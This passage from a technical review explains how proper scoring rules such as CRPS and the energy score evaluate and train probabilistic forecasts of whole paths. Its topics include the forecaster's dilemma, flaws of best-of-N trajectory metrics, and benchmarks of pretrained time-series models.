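Koochali and colleagues also object that CRPS-Sum reacts unevenly to errors in correlation. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the sum has variance 2(1 + ρ). If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3, the expected score rises by 0.6%. If the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is −0.3, it rises by 13%. The second increase is larger because the forecast variance of the sum is 1.4 instead of 0.4, a much larger relative error than 2.6 instead of 3.6. This is reasonable for a score of the total, but it makes CRPS-Sum a poor measure of dependence in general. Users who also need forecasts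 for the individual variables learn little from a good CRPS-Sum unless the ordinary CRPS is reported too.

### Why we can't score only the extreme days

People often care most about rare, costly events, so it seems natural to look back at the floods or shortages that occurred and compare the forecasts for those occasions. This makes a proper score improper. Allen and colleagues describe the problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, in their work on high-impact events. If we multiply the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the expected score under G is

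E[w(Y) S(F, Y)] = E[w(Y)] × (expected score of F when outcomes follow G_w),

where G_w is the true distribution with each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight and then rescaled to add up to 1. The best forecast is therefore G_w instead of G. If w is 1 for extremes and 0 otherwise, the best forecast is that an extreme is certain.

Suppose demand is 10 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, and an alarmist always predicts 30.

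| Forecaster | Average CRPS on days with demand of 30 | Average CRPS on all days | Threshold-weighted CRPS on all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The last column emphasises high demand by replacing every value below a threshold, here 20, with the threshold itself before computing the CRPS. This score is proper by the transformation principle. Differences among values below the threshold no longer affect it, but false alarms do, because it still uses every day.

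Allen and colleagues extend this to the energy score and other kernel scores:

twES(F, y) = E‖v(X) − v(y)‖ − ½ E‖v(X) − v(X′)‖,

where v is the transformation, which they call a chaining function. One of their motives is that several moderate values can do great damage together. For the shop, such an event might be a high two-day total without an exceptional day. We can then let v leave every path in the dangerous set unchanged and replace all others with one fixed path.

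For the test forecasts, suppose the dangerous event is a total of at least 4, and (0, 0) replaces every other path. A's paths stay the same, while both of B's become (0, 0). If A is the truth, the expected scores are 0.707 for A and 1.414 for B, a larger gap than under the ordinary energy score. Using (1, 1) as the replacement path instead halves both scores, so the penalty for a missed event or false alarm depends on how far the replacement path is from the dangerous paths.

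Another proper approach, outcome weighting, scores only the occasions when the event occurs. It avoids the dilemma by first restricting the forecast to that event. The alarmist then gains nothing by exaggerating the event's probability, because the score doesn't depend on it. As Allen notes, the score is undefined if no ensemble member reaches the event, as in forecast B. Adding a proper score for whether the event occurs takes its probability into account, but the outcome-weighted part remains undefined for such an ensemble.

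Extreme events remain rare whichever of these methods is used. If an event occurs in 5% of forecast periods, 100 periods contain about five examples. Allen warns that weighted scores may have less power to distinguish two forecasts overall, although any difference they do detect is easier to interpret. Rasp and colleagues evaluate rainfall thresholds only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, a moderate amount, because correctly forecast events above that are too rare for a reliable comparison.

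## What do path scores show that step-by-step and best-of-N measures hide?

Scores for single steps ignore how values combine into paths. Researchers who predict the movement of pedestrians and cars often use best-of-N measures, which compare whole paths but count only the sampled path closest to the outcome. These measures therefore barely depend on how probable the forecast made each path. The energy score takes into account both how values combine and how probable each path is. How much this changes the ranking of forecasts varies between fields.

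### The closest of N sampled paths

For a predicted pedestrian path, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. When a model samples N paths, researchers often report only the smallest error among them, called minADE or minFDE. According to *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving*, most new papers use ADE and FDE or these minimum versions, despite growing evidence of their flaws.

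If a pedestrian may turn left or right, the smallest error among the sampled paths is the same whether one path or nearly all of them took the correct turn. Using the minimum is still a reasonable idea, because a good model samples both turns and it seems unfair to penalise the paths for the turn that didn't happen.

Suppose a pedestrian takes path A with probability 0.9 and path B with probability 0.1, and the distance between the paths is 1. A forecast gives A the probability q and draws N independent paths. If A occurs, the smallest error is 1 only when all N draws are B, and otherwise it is 0. The expected error is therefore

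0.9(1 − q)^N + 0.1q^N.

For N of 2 or more, this is smallest when q/(1 − q) = 9^(1/(N − 1)).

| Sampled paths | Best q | Expected error at the best q | Expected error at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.008 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.53 | below 0.001 | 0.012 |

With six paths, the forecast with the lowest expected error gives A a probability of 0.61. The honest forecast, which gives A a probability of 0.90, has more than six times the expected error, because when B occurs, there is a 53% chance that all six draws were A. Even a 50:50 forecast has a lower expected error than the honest one, at 0.016. A car that relied on the forecast with the lowest expected error would put the chance of B at 39% instead of 10%.

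Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, use this kind of two-outcome case to prove that the best-of-N error is not strictly proper. With one sample, the forecast with the lowest expected error gives the more likely outcome probability 1. With three or more, the best forecast probability lies between the true probability and ½, and it approaches ½ as N grows. The true probability is the best forecast only when N = 2. The expected error then equals the expected energy score, since both are (1 − q)² if A occurs and q² if B occurs, where q is the forecast probability of A. The energy score is designed to have its lowest expected value at the true probability, so it does not depend on choosing the right N.

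For continuous outcomes, the best-of-N error can favour forecasts that are too wide or too narrow. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that for very large N the best forecast density is proportional to the square root of the true one. For a single normal value, this makes the standard deviation 1.41 times too large. With N = 2, the best normal forecast has only 0.55 times the true standard deviation. (The square root applies to a single value. For a position on a plane, the same argument gives a power of ⅔.)

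Shahroudi and colleagues also prove that the smallest error tends to zero as N grows for any forecast that covers all possible outcomes, no matter how badly it distributes the probability. Results with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, an earlier workshop paper by Shahroudi and Kull, reports a simulation in which the minFDE of a correct forecast fell from 0.020 with 50 paths to 0.004 with 300, while the energy score of the final position only fell from 0.107 to 0.105.

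Averaging the error over all N paths doesn't solve the problem, because without a spread term the average rewards overconfident forecasts. Shahroudi and colleagues propose three versions of the energy score for movement on a plane. The first uses the distance between whole paths. The second scores each coordinate over time and averages over the coordinates, so it misses errors in how the coordinates are related. The third scores the position at each time and averages over time, so it misses errors in how the steps are related. In their small constructed examples, only the whole-path version detects both errors. They use the plug-in estimator, whose bias disappears as N grows, whereas the best-of-N error doesn't estimate a fixed quantity as N changes.

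Best-of-N measures are useful when a planner wants a short list of paths that includes unlikely ones, because the smallest error shows whether the list covers what happened. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* observes that leading models on two driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, are trained to suit benchmark measures that encourage conflicting behaviour. It proposes training a model to predict the distribution first, then choosing the list of paths that each measure requires from that distribution. Choosing which paths to show a planner is then separate from estimating how probable they are.

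### Fitting a simulator to real drivers

The same measures can distort a model when researchers use them to set its parameters. Zhou and colleagues examine simulators of one car following another, where random variation in acceleration or in the preferred gap makes every run different. They analyse three ways to compare many runs with one recorded path. Let μ and V be the mean path and total variance of the simulator, and μ₀ and V₀ those of real driving. With squared distances and many runs, the expected errors are:

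| What the modeller minimises | Expected error | Effect on the simulator's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the runs | ‖μ − μ₀‖² + V + V₀ | shrinks it to zero if the mean can stay fixed |
| Error of the average run | ‖μ − μ₀‖² + V₀ | leaves it undetermined |
| Error of the closest run | depends on the number of runs | changes with the number of runs |

For normally distributed paths with K independent steps, Zhou and colleagues find that, as the number of runs grows, the standard deviation that minimises the closest-run error approaches √(1 + 2/K) times the true one. For 100 steps, that limit is only 1% too large, but reaching it would take an astronomical number of runs. With 100 runs, the error is lowest when the standard deviation is only about a quarter of the true one. On a long path, random deviations almost never match the real ones at many steps at once, so runs that stay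 near the mean usually come closer. Real driving has fewer independent sources of variation than this example, so the effect would be weaker.

An earlier study found that the closest-run error recovered known parameters well, but Zhou and colleagues point out that success at one fixed number of runs doesn't show that the method works in general.

They recommend maximum likelihood if the simulator's transition density is available, and otherwise the fair energy score. In tests with repeated recordings of 11 drivers, the energy score gave the best predictions of new paths among the methods that only require simulation. But both simulators produced ranges that were too narrow and missed persistent disturbances. Fitting with a proper score can find the best distribution a simulator can produce, but that distribution may still describe real driving poorly.

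### Epidemic curves

Groups that collect epidemic forecasts have usually asked for quantiles for each week and scored them with the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score* (Bay, Mu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can miss unrealistic paths. The study simulated epidemics with 60 time points and scored two forecasts of 100 paths each. The first came from the same model as the outcome. The second shuffled the first forecast's values among its paths at each time point, which turned smooth epidemic curves into jagged ones. Over 200 repetitions, the WIS was identical for both forecasts, but the mean energy score was 750 for the intact paths and 830 for the shuffled ones, an increase of 11%.

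Bay and colleagues then scored real projections from the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub for the 2023–24 US influenza season. Each team submitted 100 paths of weekly hospital admissions per location for six scenarios, which combined three levels of vaccination with two possible dominant strains. Six models covered more than one location. When these were ranked by both scores for each scenario and location, the mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.87, and the rankings were identical in 49.7% of cases.

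The two scores mostly agreed, but about half the rankings differed somewhere. These differences don't show which score identified the better model. They could come from dependence between weeks, from the different ways the scores combine weekly errors, or from the limited set of quantiles used to approximate the WIS. All the locations shared a single influenza season, so their results are far from independent.

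The energy score gave sensible results for the scenarios. Bay and colleagues pooled the paths of all the models into one ensemble, which scored best in the three scenarios where the H1N1 strain dominated, as it did that season. In one of these scenarios, the ensemble beat a simple baseline in 24 of 51 locations. The baseline had a large advantage because it used new data every week to forecast four weeks ahead, while the teams made their projections months in advance.

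To compare states of different sizes, Bay and colleagues divide the energy score by total observed admissions. This doesn't change the ranking of models for one location and scenario. But the divisor depends on the outcome, so an average of these normalised scores over locations or seasons may be improper.

Some of the dependence may also be unavailable for scoring even when teams submit paths. The hub did not record which path in one state belonged with which path in another, so Bay and colleagues could compute a joint score over the states for only one model, their own. Its projections for each state were calibrated independently, so they could pair the paths at random, and 50 different pairings gave almost the same score.

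### Turning quantiles into paths

Pretrained models that output only quantiles have no paths to score until someone completes the quantiles. A completion draws a probability level for each step, interpolates between the reported quantiles to find the matching value, and specifies how the levels are related:

- Independent completion draws a new level at every step.
- Fully coupled (comonotone) completion draws one level and uses it for the whole path. A path that starts at its 90th percentile stays there.
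- A fitted AR(1) copula lies between the two. It draws a standard normal number for the first step and then updates it by z_t = φz_{t−1} + √(1 − φ²)ε_t, where ε_t is new standard normal noise. The level at step t is Φ(z_t), with Φ the standard normal distribution function. Baron and colleagues estimate φ from the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' own history.

If the shop's daily demand is normal with variance 1, the 28-day total has a standard deviation of 12.0 when φ = 0.7, 5.3 when the days are independent, and 28 when they are fully coupled.

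The quantiles also don't specify the tails. If the lowest and highest reported quantiles are at 10% and 90%, a fifth of the probability at each step lies outside them. The completion can hold the outermost values constant or extend them with exponential tails.

### Pretrained models on fps-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced Forecast Path Score Bench (fps-bench) in October 2026, along with their model PathFM, to compare pretrained models on whole paths. The benchmark uses 94 tasks from fev-bench and, by default, 32 paths per forecast. PathFM generates complete paths directly. For the quantile models, Yao and colleagues tried several ways of completing their forecasts into paths and reported the best.

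The benchmark combines six scores: the energy score, the differenced energy score, the variogram score of order 0.5, and the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the first crossing of a threshold. It applies them to one variable at a time, so the main result doesn't measure dependence between variables. It divides each loss by that of Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The final result is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks and scores, so higher is better. A geometric mean gives very small losses a lot of influence, so the aggregate is not a proper score, even though the six scores are.

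PathFM-300M, the larger version of the model, reached 0.5458, and TimesFM-3 with AR(1) completion reached 0.5446. The difference is not significant (95% interval −0.0100 to 0.0129). The table gives the remaining loss as a percentage of Seasonal Naive's, so lower is better. Each completion uses whichever treatment of the tails worked better.

| Paths | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully coupled | 52.6% | 54.0% |
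| Independent | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Fitted AR(1) copula | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| PathFM-300M, for comparison | 45.4% | 45.4% |

The completion matters more here than the choice between the two quantile models. TimesFM-3 has better marginal forecasts than Chronos-2 on fev-bench, but its paths score worse with independent completion than Chronos-2's do with the AR(1) copula. More complicated completions, including one that copied blocks of past ranks, did not beat the AR(1) copula.

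The near-tie also conceals differences between the six scores:

| Remaining loss | PathFM-300M | TimesFM-3 with AR(1) | Toto-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 50.1% | 49.4% | 73.7% |
| Differenced energy score | 54.1% | 54.3% | 114.9% |
| Variogram score | 37.0% | 38.3% | 61.8% |
| CRPS of the total | 45.2% | 44.1% | 59.6% |
| CRPS of the maximum | 47.7% | 51.4% | 113.7% |
| CRPS of the first crossing | 40.8% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

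PathFM is clearly ahead on the maximum, while TimesFM-3 is ahead on the total and the first crossing. For a user who cares about one of these, its row is more useful than the average. Toto-1.0, an older model, also samples its own paths, but its day-to-day changes and maxima are worse than Seasonal Naive's, so generating paths directly does not guarantee that they are realistic.

To test whether PathFM has learned useful dependence between steps, Yao and colleagues kept all 128 values that PathFM-300M sampled at each step and changed only which values shared a path. The remaining loss was 44.8% for PathFM's own paths, 46.8% after re-pairing with the AR(1) copula, and 53.3% after independent re-pairing. PathFM's advantage over the AR(1) copula was 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7), and its own pairing was better on all six scores. Every step-by-step score was the same for all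 three versions.

The AR(1) copula, with one estimated number per series, achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that PathFM's paths achieved over independent paths. But it requires enough history to estimate that number. When both models were given only the last 64 values of each series, PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 with AR(1) was 3.2 points (interval 1.3 to 5.4). With up to 8,192 values, the lead was 0.7 points and not significant.

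In a separate test on 35 tasks with several variables, PathFM-300M had the lowest variogram score across variables, 0.1407. TimesFM-3 scored 0.1415 when its completion also used past correlations between variables, and this difference was not significant either.

PathFM-300M's forecasts are somewhat overconfident. With 512 paths, its 90% intervals contained only 86.5% of the outcomes. The rankings include models available by 26 September 2026. Yao and colleagues list three newer ones (t0-gamma, QiYao-M and EXAONE Finance 1.0). All three output only quantiles and would also need a completion.

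Yao and colleagues also tested models on chaotic systems, where small errors grow so fast that no forecast can follow the true path for long. A fine-tuned Chronos-2 had a lower point error over 256 steps than a fine-tuned Chronos-1 (33.3 compared with 39.7), but its path over 4,096 steps was much less realistic. The distance between the distribution of its values and the real system's was 9.69, compared with 0.41 for Chronos-1. Part of this difference arose because Chronos-1 sampled each continuation, while Chronos-2 repeatedly fed its own point forecasts back in, which tends to remove variability.

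### Does a low CRPS with a high energy score reveal wrong dependence?

Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest that it does, since the CRPS checks only the marginals and the energy score checks the whole path. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a high energy score. Suppose again that a shop's demand has variance 1 on each of 28 days, and that every forecast has the correct marginals:

| True demand | Forecast | Average daily CRPS | Energy score |
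|---|---|---|---|
| Same every day | same every day | 0.56 | 2.99 |
| Same every day | independent days | 0.56 | 3.41 |
| Independent days | independent days | 0.56 | 3.71 |
| Independent days | same every day | 0.56 | 4.13 |

A perfect forecast for independent days has an energy score of 3.71, which is worse than the 3.41 of a forecast with completely wrong dependence for the other kind of demand. The CRPS is 0.56 in every row. The energy score is higher for independent days because each day varies separately, so even the best forecast is further from the outcome on average. Someone who sees only the CRPS and an energy score of 3.71 can't tell whether the forecast's dependence is wrong.

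Comparing the forecast with a competitor helps only if the two have the same marginals. Suppose demand is certain to be 0 every day, and two forecasters each predict a single path with certainty. One misses by 3 units on a single day, and the other misses by 1 unit on each of four days. The first has the lower summed CRPS, 3 compared with 4, but the higher energy score, 3 compared with 2. The ranking reverses because the CRPS adds up the daily errors, while the energy score takes the square root of their summed squares. Dependence can't explain the reversal, because neither forecast has any variation.

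The comparison needs a reference forecast with the same marginals, scored on the same occasions. Re-pairing the sampled values produces one, as Yao and colleagues did to test PathFM and Choi and colleagues did in their experiments. If a re-paired version has a significantly lower energy score, the original paths misrepresent dependence in a way that the CRPS can't show.

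## How does a scoring rule train a generative forecasting model?

A generative forecasting model turns a history and some random noise into a sampled path. To train one, we generate a few paths for a date in the past, score them against the path that followed, and adjust the model's weights to lower the score. The energy score suits this procedure because it requires only sampled paths and is differentiable.

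### The training step

Write g(h, z) for the path that a neural network produces from a history h and a noise vector z. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a history h from past data, together with the path y that followed it.
2. Draw M independent noise vectors z₁, …, z_M, with M at least 2.
3. Run the network once for each vector to get the paths xᵢ = g(h, zᵢ).
4. Compute the fair energy score of the M paths against y.
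5. Differentiate the score with respect to the network's weights and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

In practice, each training step averages the gradient over a batch of histories. We can differentiate the score because the noise doesn't depend on the weights. Once the noise is drawn, each path is a deterministic function of the weights, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to every weight. With so few paths, the plug-in estimator would train the network to make its forecasts too narrow, so most of the work described here uses the fair estimator.

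### How the two terms move a path

With β = 1, the gradient of the fair score with respect to path xᵢ is

(1/M) × [u(xᵢ − y) − average of u(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all j ≠ i],

where u(v) = v/‖v‖ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of v. Training moves the path in the opposite direction. The error term therefore pulls it towards the outcome, with the same force however far away the outcome is. The spread term pushes it away from the other paths, and this push is as strong as the pull only if the other paths all lie in the same direction.

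Suppose the model forecasts one day's demand with two samples, 8 and 10, and the outcome is 13. The 10 rises because the outcome pulls it up and the 8 pushes it up. The outcome also pulls the 8 up, but the 10 pushes it down with equal force, so the 8 stays where it is. If the outcome is 9, the pull and push on each sample cancel, and neither moves.

When the forecast distribution is correct, the outcome and the other samples come from the same distribution. At any point, the average pull toward the outcome then cancels the average push away from the other samples, so the expected gradient is zero.

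A zero gradient does not imply a correct forecast. Suppose the truth is forecast A from the earlier example, with the paths (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the model starts from forecast B, with (0, 2) and (2, 0). If we follow the gradient of the exact expected score, B's paths move towards each other and stop at (0.42, 1.58) and (1.58, 0.42). The expected score falls only from 1.293 to 1.225, while the true distribution would score 0.707. This is a saddle point, so a small disturbance, such as the random noise in real training, is enough to get the model moving again. Still, strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution is the unique minimum of the expected score, not that gradient descent will reach it.

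### Why one observed future is enough

The model has to learn a whole distribution, but we have only one outcome for each past date. One is enough because the expected score is an average over outcomes, so the score for a single observed outcome is an unbiased estimate of it, and the gradient of that score is an unbiased estimate of the expected score's gradient. The energy distance between forecast and truth also contains the spread of the outcomes, ½ E‖Y − Y′‖, which we could estimate only from two futures for the same history. We can ignore this term in training because it doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is zero.

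If A is the true distribution, the training update from each date moves all the sampled paths towards that date's outcome. The outcomes differ between dates, but the network has to use the same weights for similar histories, so it cannot match each outcome separately. Over many dates, the updates balance when half the samples are near (0, 0) and half are near (2, 2).

Some evidence on extra targets comes from outside forecasting. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the energy score to train a language model that predicts one vector for every four tokens (short pieces of text). Their encoder is random, so it can produce many target vectors for the same text. The model still learned with one target instead of 100, but its benchmark score fell from 4.70 to 4.50 (higher is better). However, the extra targets were noisy versions of the same text,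 not alternative continuations.

The gradient is unbiased only for data not already used in training. If a network is trained on the same histories many times, it can memorise them and forecast each observed path with certainty, which gives a perfect training score of 0. To guard against this, practitioners usually stop training when the score on separate validation data no longer improves.

Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, prove a convergence result for training on a single long series, where neighbouring examples are not independent. As the series gets longer, the weights with the lowest average training score approach those with the lowest expected score. The main assumptions are:

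- the distribution of the series settles down over time
- observations far apart become nearly independent
- the scores do not have extremely heavy tails
- only one set of weights gives the lowest expected score.

Neural networks violate the last condition, because many different sets of weights produce the same forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the forecast distributions to converge anyway, but do not prove it. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights. Even then, the forecast is the true distribution only if the network can represent it.

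### How many paths to generate

The network runs M times for each history, so training time grows roughly in proportion to M. Computing the distances between the paths adds little time when M is small. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' weather experiment, one pass through the training data took 14 seconds with 2 samples per history, 54 with 10, and 259 with 50.

More paths make the gradient less noisy, but how much less depends on what the network has to learn. Suppose two values are independent and normal with variance 1, and the model already has the right distribution, so its gradient is pure noise. The model generates the first value as z₁ and the second as ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂, where ρ is the correlation it has to learn. The table shows the variance of the gradient for one history, as a multiple of what it would be with unlimited paths.

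| Paths per history | Gradient for a mean | Gradient for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| 32 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.6 |

For the mean, most of the noise comes from the outcome, and extra paths cannot remove it. When there are few paths, nearly all the noise for the correlation comes from sampling them. More paths per history average out this sampling noise, as do more histories or repeated passes over the same ones with new random draws. If the amount of computation depends on the total number of generated paths, about 7 per history is most efficient for learning the correlation in this example. With 2 per history, the same precision takes about 35% more paths in total, and with 100 it takes more than twice as many.

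Published experiments also favour small numbers of samples. Shao and colleagues' benchmark score rose from 4.37 with 2 samples to 4.70 with 8, but only to 4.72 with 12. Pacchiardi and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 2 or 3 samples, but they evaluated each point on the map separately, so their results would not show whether more samples helped the model learn dependence between points.

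### From hand poses to weather maps

Bouchacourt, Kumar and Nowozin (2016) used an early version of this method in *DISCO Nets* to train a network that predicts the three-dimensional positions of 14 hand joints from a depth image, in which some fingers may be hidden. The network combined features of the image with 200 random numbers and produced a different plausible pose for each draw. The training loss was the average distance to the true pose minus γ times the average distance between sampled poses. With γ = ½ this is the energy score, and they used its fair estimator.

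They also trained the network with the spread term reduced or removed. The energy score on test images was 92.9 millimetres without the spread term (γ = 0), 89.9 with half its weight (γ = 0.25) and 83.8 with its full weight (γ = 0.5). The full spread term also made the correlations between joints more realistic, although they show this only in a figure.

At the time, a popular way to train such networks was with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the critic, learns to tell generated samples from real ones while the generator learns to produce samples that the critic mistakes for real. The critic can learn which differences matter, which is useful for images, where distances between pixel values mean little. But training can fail to converge, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of sample (mode collapse). Bouchacourt and colleagues got an energy score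 of 443 from a conditional GAN trained from scratch. The score improved to 129 when they gave the GAN the image-processing layers of their own trained network, still much worse than 83.8.

Pacchiardi and colleagues brought the approach to forecasting and tested it on two simulated chaotic systems and on global weather maps of 2,048 grid points, forecast three days ahead. The table gives the calibration error for one of the chaotic systems (Lorenz96) and for the weather maps. This error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the forecast intervals. WGAN-GP is a more stable type of GAN. Where no adversarial setting was best on every measure, the table uses the one that Pacchiardi and colleagues chose as the best compromise.

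| Training method | Lorenz96 | Weather maps |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.021 | 0.086 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.165 | 0.101 |
| Original GAN | 0.370 | 0.363 |

The energy score needed much less tuning than the GANs. On Lorenz96, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 6 learning rates for the energy score, 392 configurations for the original GAN and 1,568 for WGAN-GP. A GAN's loss also can't be used to choose settings or decide when to stop, because the critic changes during training and the loss has no fixed scale. On the weather maps, WGAN-GP came fairly close to the energy score and took 7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 54 for the energy score with 10 samples. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that specially designed adversarial training might do better.

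These earlier models all forecast a single future time, whereas later models apply the score to the whole path. One influence on the later models was engression, a method by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen that adds noise to a model's inputs and trains it with a strictly proper score. Because the noise passes through the network, it can change the shape of the forecast distribution and the dependence between steps, which simple noise added to the output cannot do.

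### Enformer, and the alternatives to energy-score training

*Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Pathak, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) combines engression with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its model, Enformer, makes M copies of the recent history, adds different noise to each, and turns every copy into a complete path for all the series. The loss is the fair energy score, computed over all series and time steps together.

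Enformer has been compared with models trained by maximum likelihood and with diffusion models. Maximum likelihood minimises the log score, so it needs the density of the observed path. A network that sends noise through many layers generally has no computable density, so the modeller must choose a family of distributions or use a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that keeps track of the density. Diffusion models avoid this restriction by learning to remove noise a little at a time, but they must run the network many times to generate one path, while Enformer needs only one run.

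The table compares the three approaches on hourly road traffic from 963 sensors. CRPS-Sum scores the total over all sensors at each hour.

| Model | Training method | One pass through the training data | Generating the test forecasts | CRPS-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | energy score | 5.4 s | 5.6 s | 0.064 |
| Transformer-MAF | likelihood, with a flow | 8.5 s | 17.8 s | 0.050 |
| TimeGrad | diffusion | 30.1 s | 44.2 s | 0.041 |

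Enformer was the fastest but least accurate of the three here. It also scored worse than TimeGrad on Wikipedia page views, but it had the best CRPS-Sum of all 11 models on the other four data sets. On solar power, it scored 0.242 and the next best model scored 0.324. The evidence is weaker for air quality, where the test covered a single 48-hour window. The small standard errors come from repeating the evaluation with different random seeds, so they do not measure how much the ranking would change with other test periods.

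The speed advantage also depends on which method is used for comparison. Shao and colleagues compared three versions of the part of their language model that generates vectors. The diffusion version needed many steps. A version trained with flow matching, a related method, came close to its best quality in 4 steps and learned faster at first. The energy-score version needed one step and eventually performed better than both.

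### Series with missing measurements

Medical records are usually missing some measurements, and the gaps can be informative because doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill. Wu, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Latent-driven Imputation and Forecasting for partially observed Time Series (LIFTS)*, model this with a hidden state that changes over time and, at each step, influences both the measurements and which of them are recorded.

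In a small example based on theirs, a patient's hidden state is normal with mean 0, a test result equals the state plus noise, and the hospital runs the test only when the state is above 0. The recorded results then average 0.80, although the average over all patients is 0. A model trained on the recorded values alone would learn the wrong distribution for the missing ones.

Wu and colleagues train LIFTS with an energy score on the recorded values and the pattern of gaps together. During training they also hide some recorded values to train the model to fill them in. They prove that this score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of the recorded values and the gaps. But the score can't determine the unrecorded values, since different assumptions about them can fit the same records, so the guarantee of recovering the full distribution holds only for a narrower class of models. In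 simulations and on hospital data, they report better forecast distributions than competing methods, especially with little training data, and much faster forecasts than a diffusion model.

### Adding the cost of a decision

A network with limited capacity or data can't get everything right, and the energy score doesn't take into account which errors are expensive. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, add the cost of acting on the forecast:

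loss = (1 − w) × energy score + w × c(a*, y), with 0 ≤ w < 1.

Here a* is the action with the lowest average cost over the sampled outcomes, and c(a*, y) is its cost when y occurs. This cost is a proper score because no forecast gives a lower expected cost than the true distribution. It isn't strictly proper, because many forecasts lead to the same action. Adding the energy score makes the combined loss strictly proper.

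The gradient of the cost reaches a sampled value only through the action:

(change in cost per unit of a*) × (change in a* per unit of the sampled value).

Samples that don't affect the best action get no gradient from this term. No sample gets one if the best action is at the limit of what is allowed, such as running a wind farm at full power. In both cases, these samples train the model only through the energy score.

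Raeth and Ludwig tested the loss on a single simulated value with two peaks, one of them costly. The model trained only with the energy score gave the costly peak too little probability, and increasing w moved its probability towards the correct 40%. With w = 1, which removes the energy score from the loss, the chosen actions were still good but the forecast distribution degenerated. The energy score thus keeps the rest of the forecast realistic.

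### Does a weak penalty for wrong dependence make it hard to learn?

The energy score often penalises errors in dependence only slightly, so it probably also gives a weak gradient for correcting them. The size of this gradient matters only relative to its noise and to the gradients for other errors, since multiplying the loss by 100 would scale all of them equally.

The energy score's signal about correlation can be surprisingly strong relative to the noise from the outcomes. Suppose a model has the correct marginals for two normally distributed values and only has to learn a correlation close to zero. If the scores are computed exactly, the energy score needs about 23% more observations than maximum likelihood to estimate the correlation equally well. The larger problem in this example is the noise from generating only a few paths, which generating more paths can reduce.

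The trade-off with other errors is harder to avoid. If a network can't fit everything, training will leave larger errors where they affect the loss least, and for the energy score that may be in the dependence. In the earlier 28-day shop example, ignoring the dependence increased the score less than setting the mean 0.6 units too high.

Lowering the exponent β would make the score more sensitive to correlations, as Stock found for evaluation, but it can make training unstable. If v is the difference between two paths, the gradient of ‖v‖^β has length β‖v‖^(β−1), which grows without limit as the paths approach each other when β is below 1. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training failed at β = 0.75, worked best at 1, and gave a useless model at 2, where the score depends only on the mean.

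Another option is to add a score that is more sensitive to dependence, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did with their weather maps. Adding the variogram score raised the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.090, while adding energy scores for small patches of the map lowered it to 0.055. Neither result shows whether the models learned dependence better, because Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the error at each grid point separately. The variogram score also needed so much memory that they had to use smaller batches, which may have affected its result.

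The other experiments do not settle the question either. The hand-pose study found better correlations with the full spread term, but reducing that term also weakens the incentive to have the right spread at each joint. Enformer's CRPS-Sum depends on how the series move together, but the study did not train the same network with a different loss. A more direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with the energy score alone and once with an added dependence score, then give both sets of forecasts the same marginals and compare the resulting paths.

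## Can a model learn joint structure from a loss that scores each point separately?

A sum of pointwise CRPS values does not measure dependence between points, so it gives a network no direct incentive to learn that dependence. Yet several leading weather models are trained on such a sum, and their maps look largely coherent.

Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of three towns, each with probability 1/3. A model can match these probabilities in several ways:

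- It can draw the storm's position, so that it rains in exactly one town.
- It can draw one number for all three towns, so that it rains everywhere with probability 1/3 and otherwise nowhere.
- It can draw separately for each town, so that all three stay dry 30% of the time.

If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the expected sum of the three CRPS values is 0.67 in every case.

*EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the problem from regional climate maps. A neural network predicted a single temperature at each grid point, and EasyUQ then turned each prediction into a distribution, separately for each point. This lowered the mean CRPS from 1.54 to 1.22. But for the highest temperature in each patch of the map, the CRPS rose from 1.51 to 2.25, because EasyUQ breaks the dependence between neighbouring points.

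### One random vector for the whole globe

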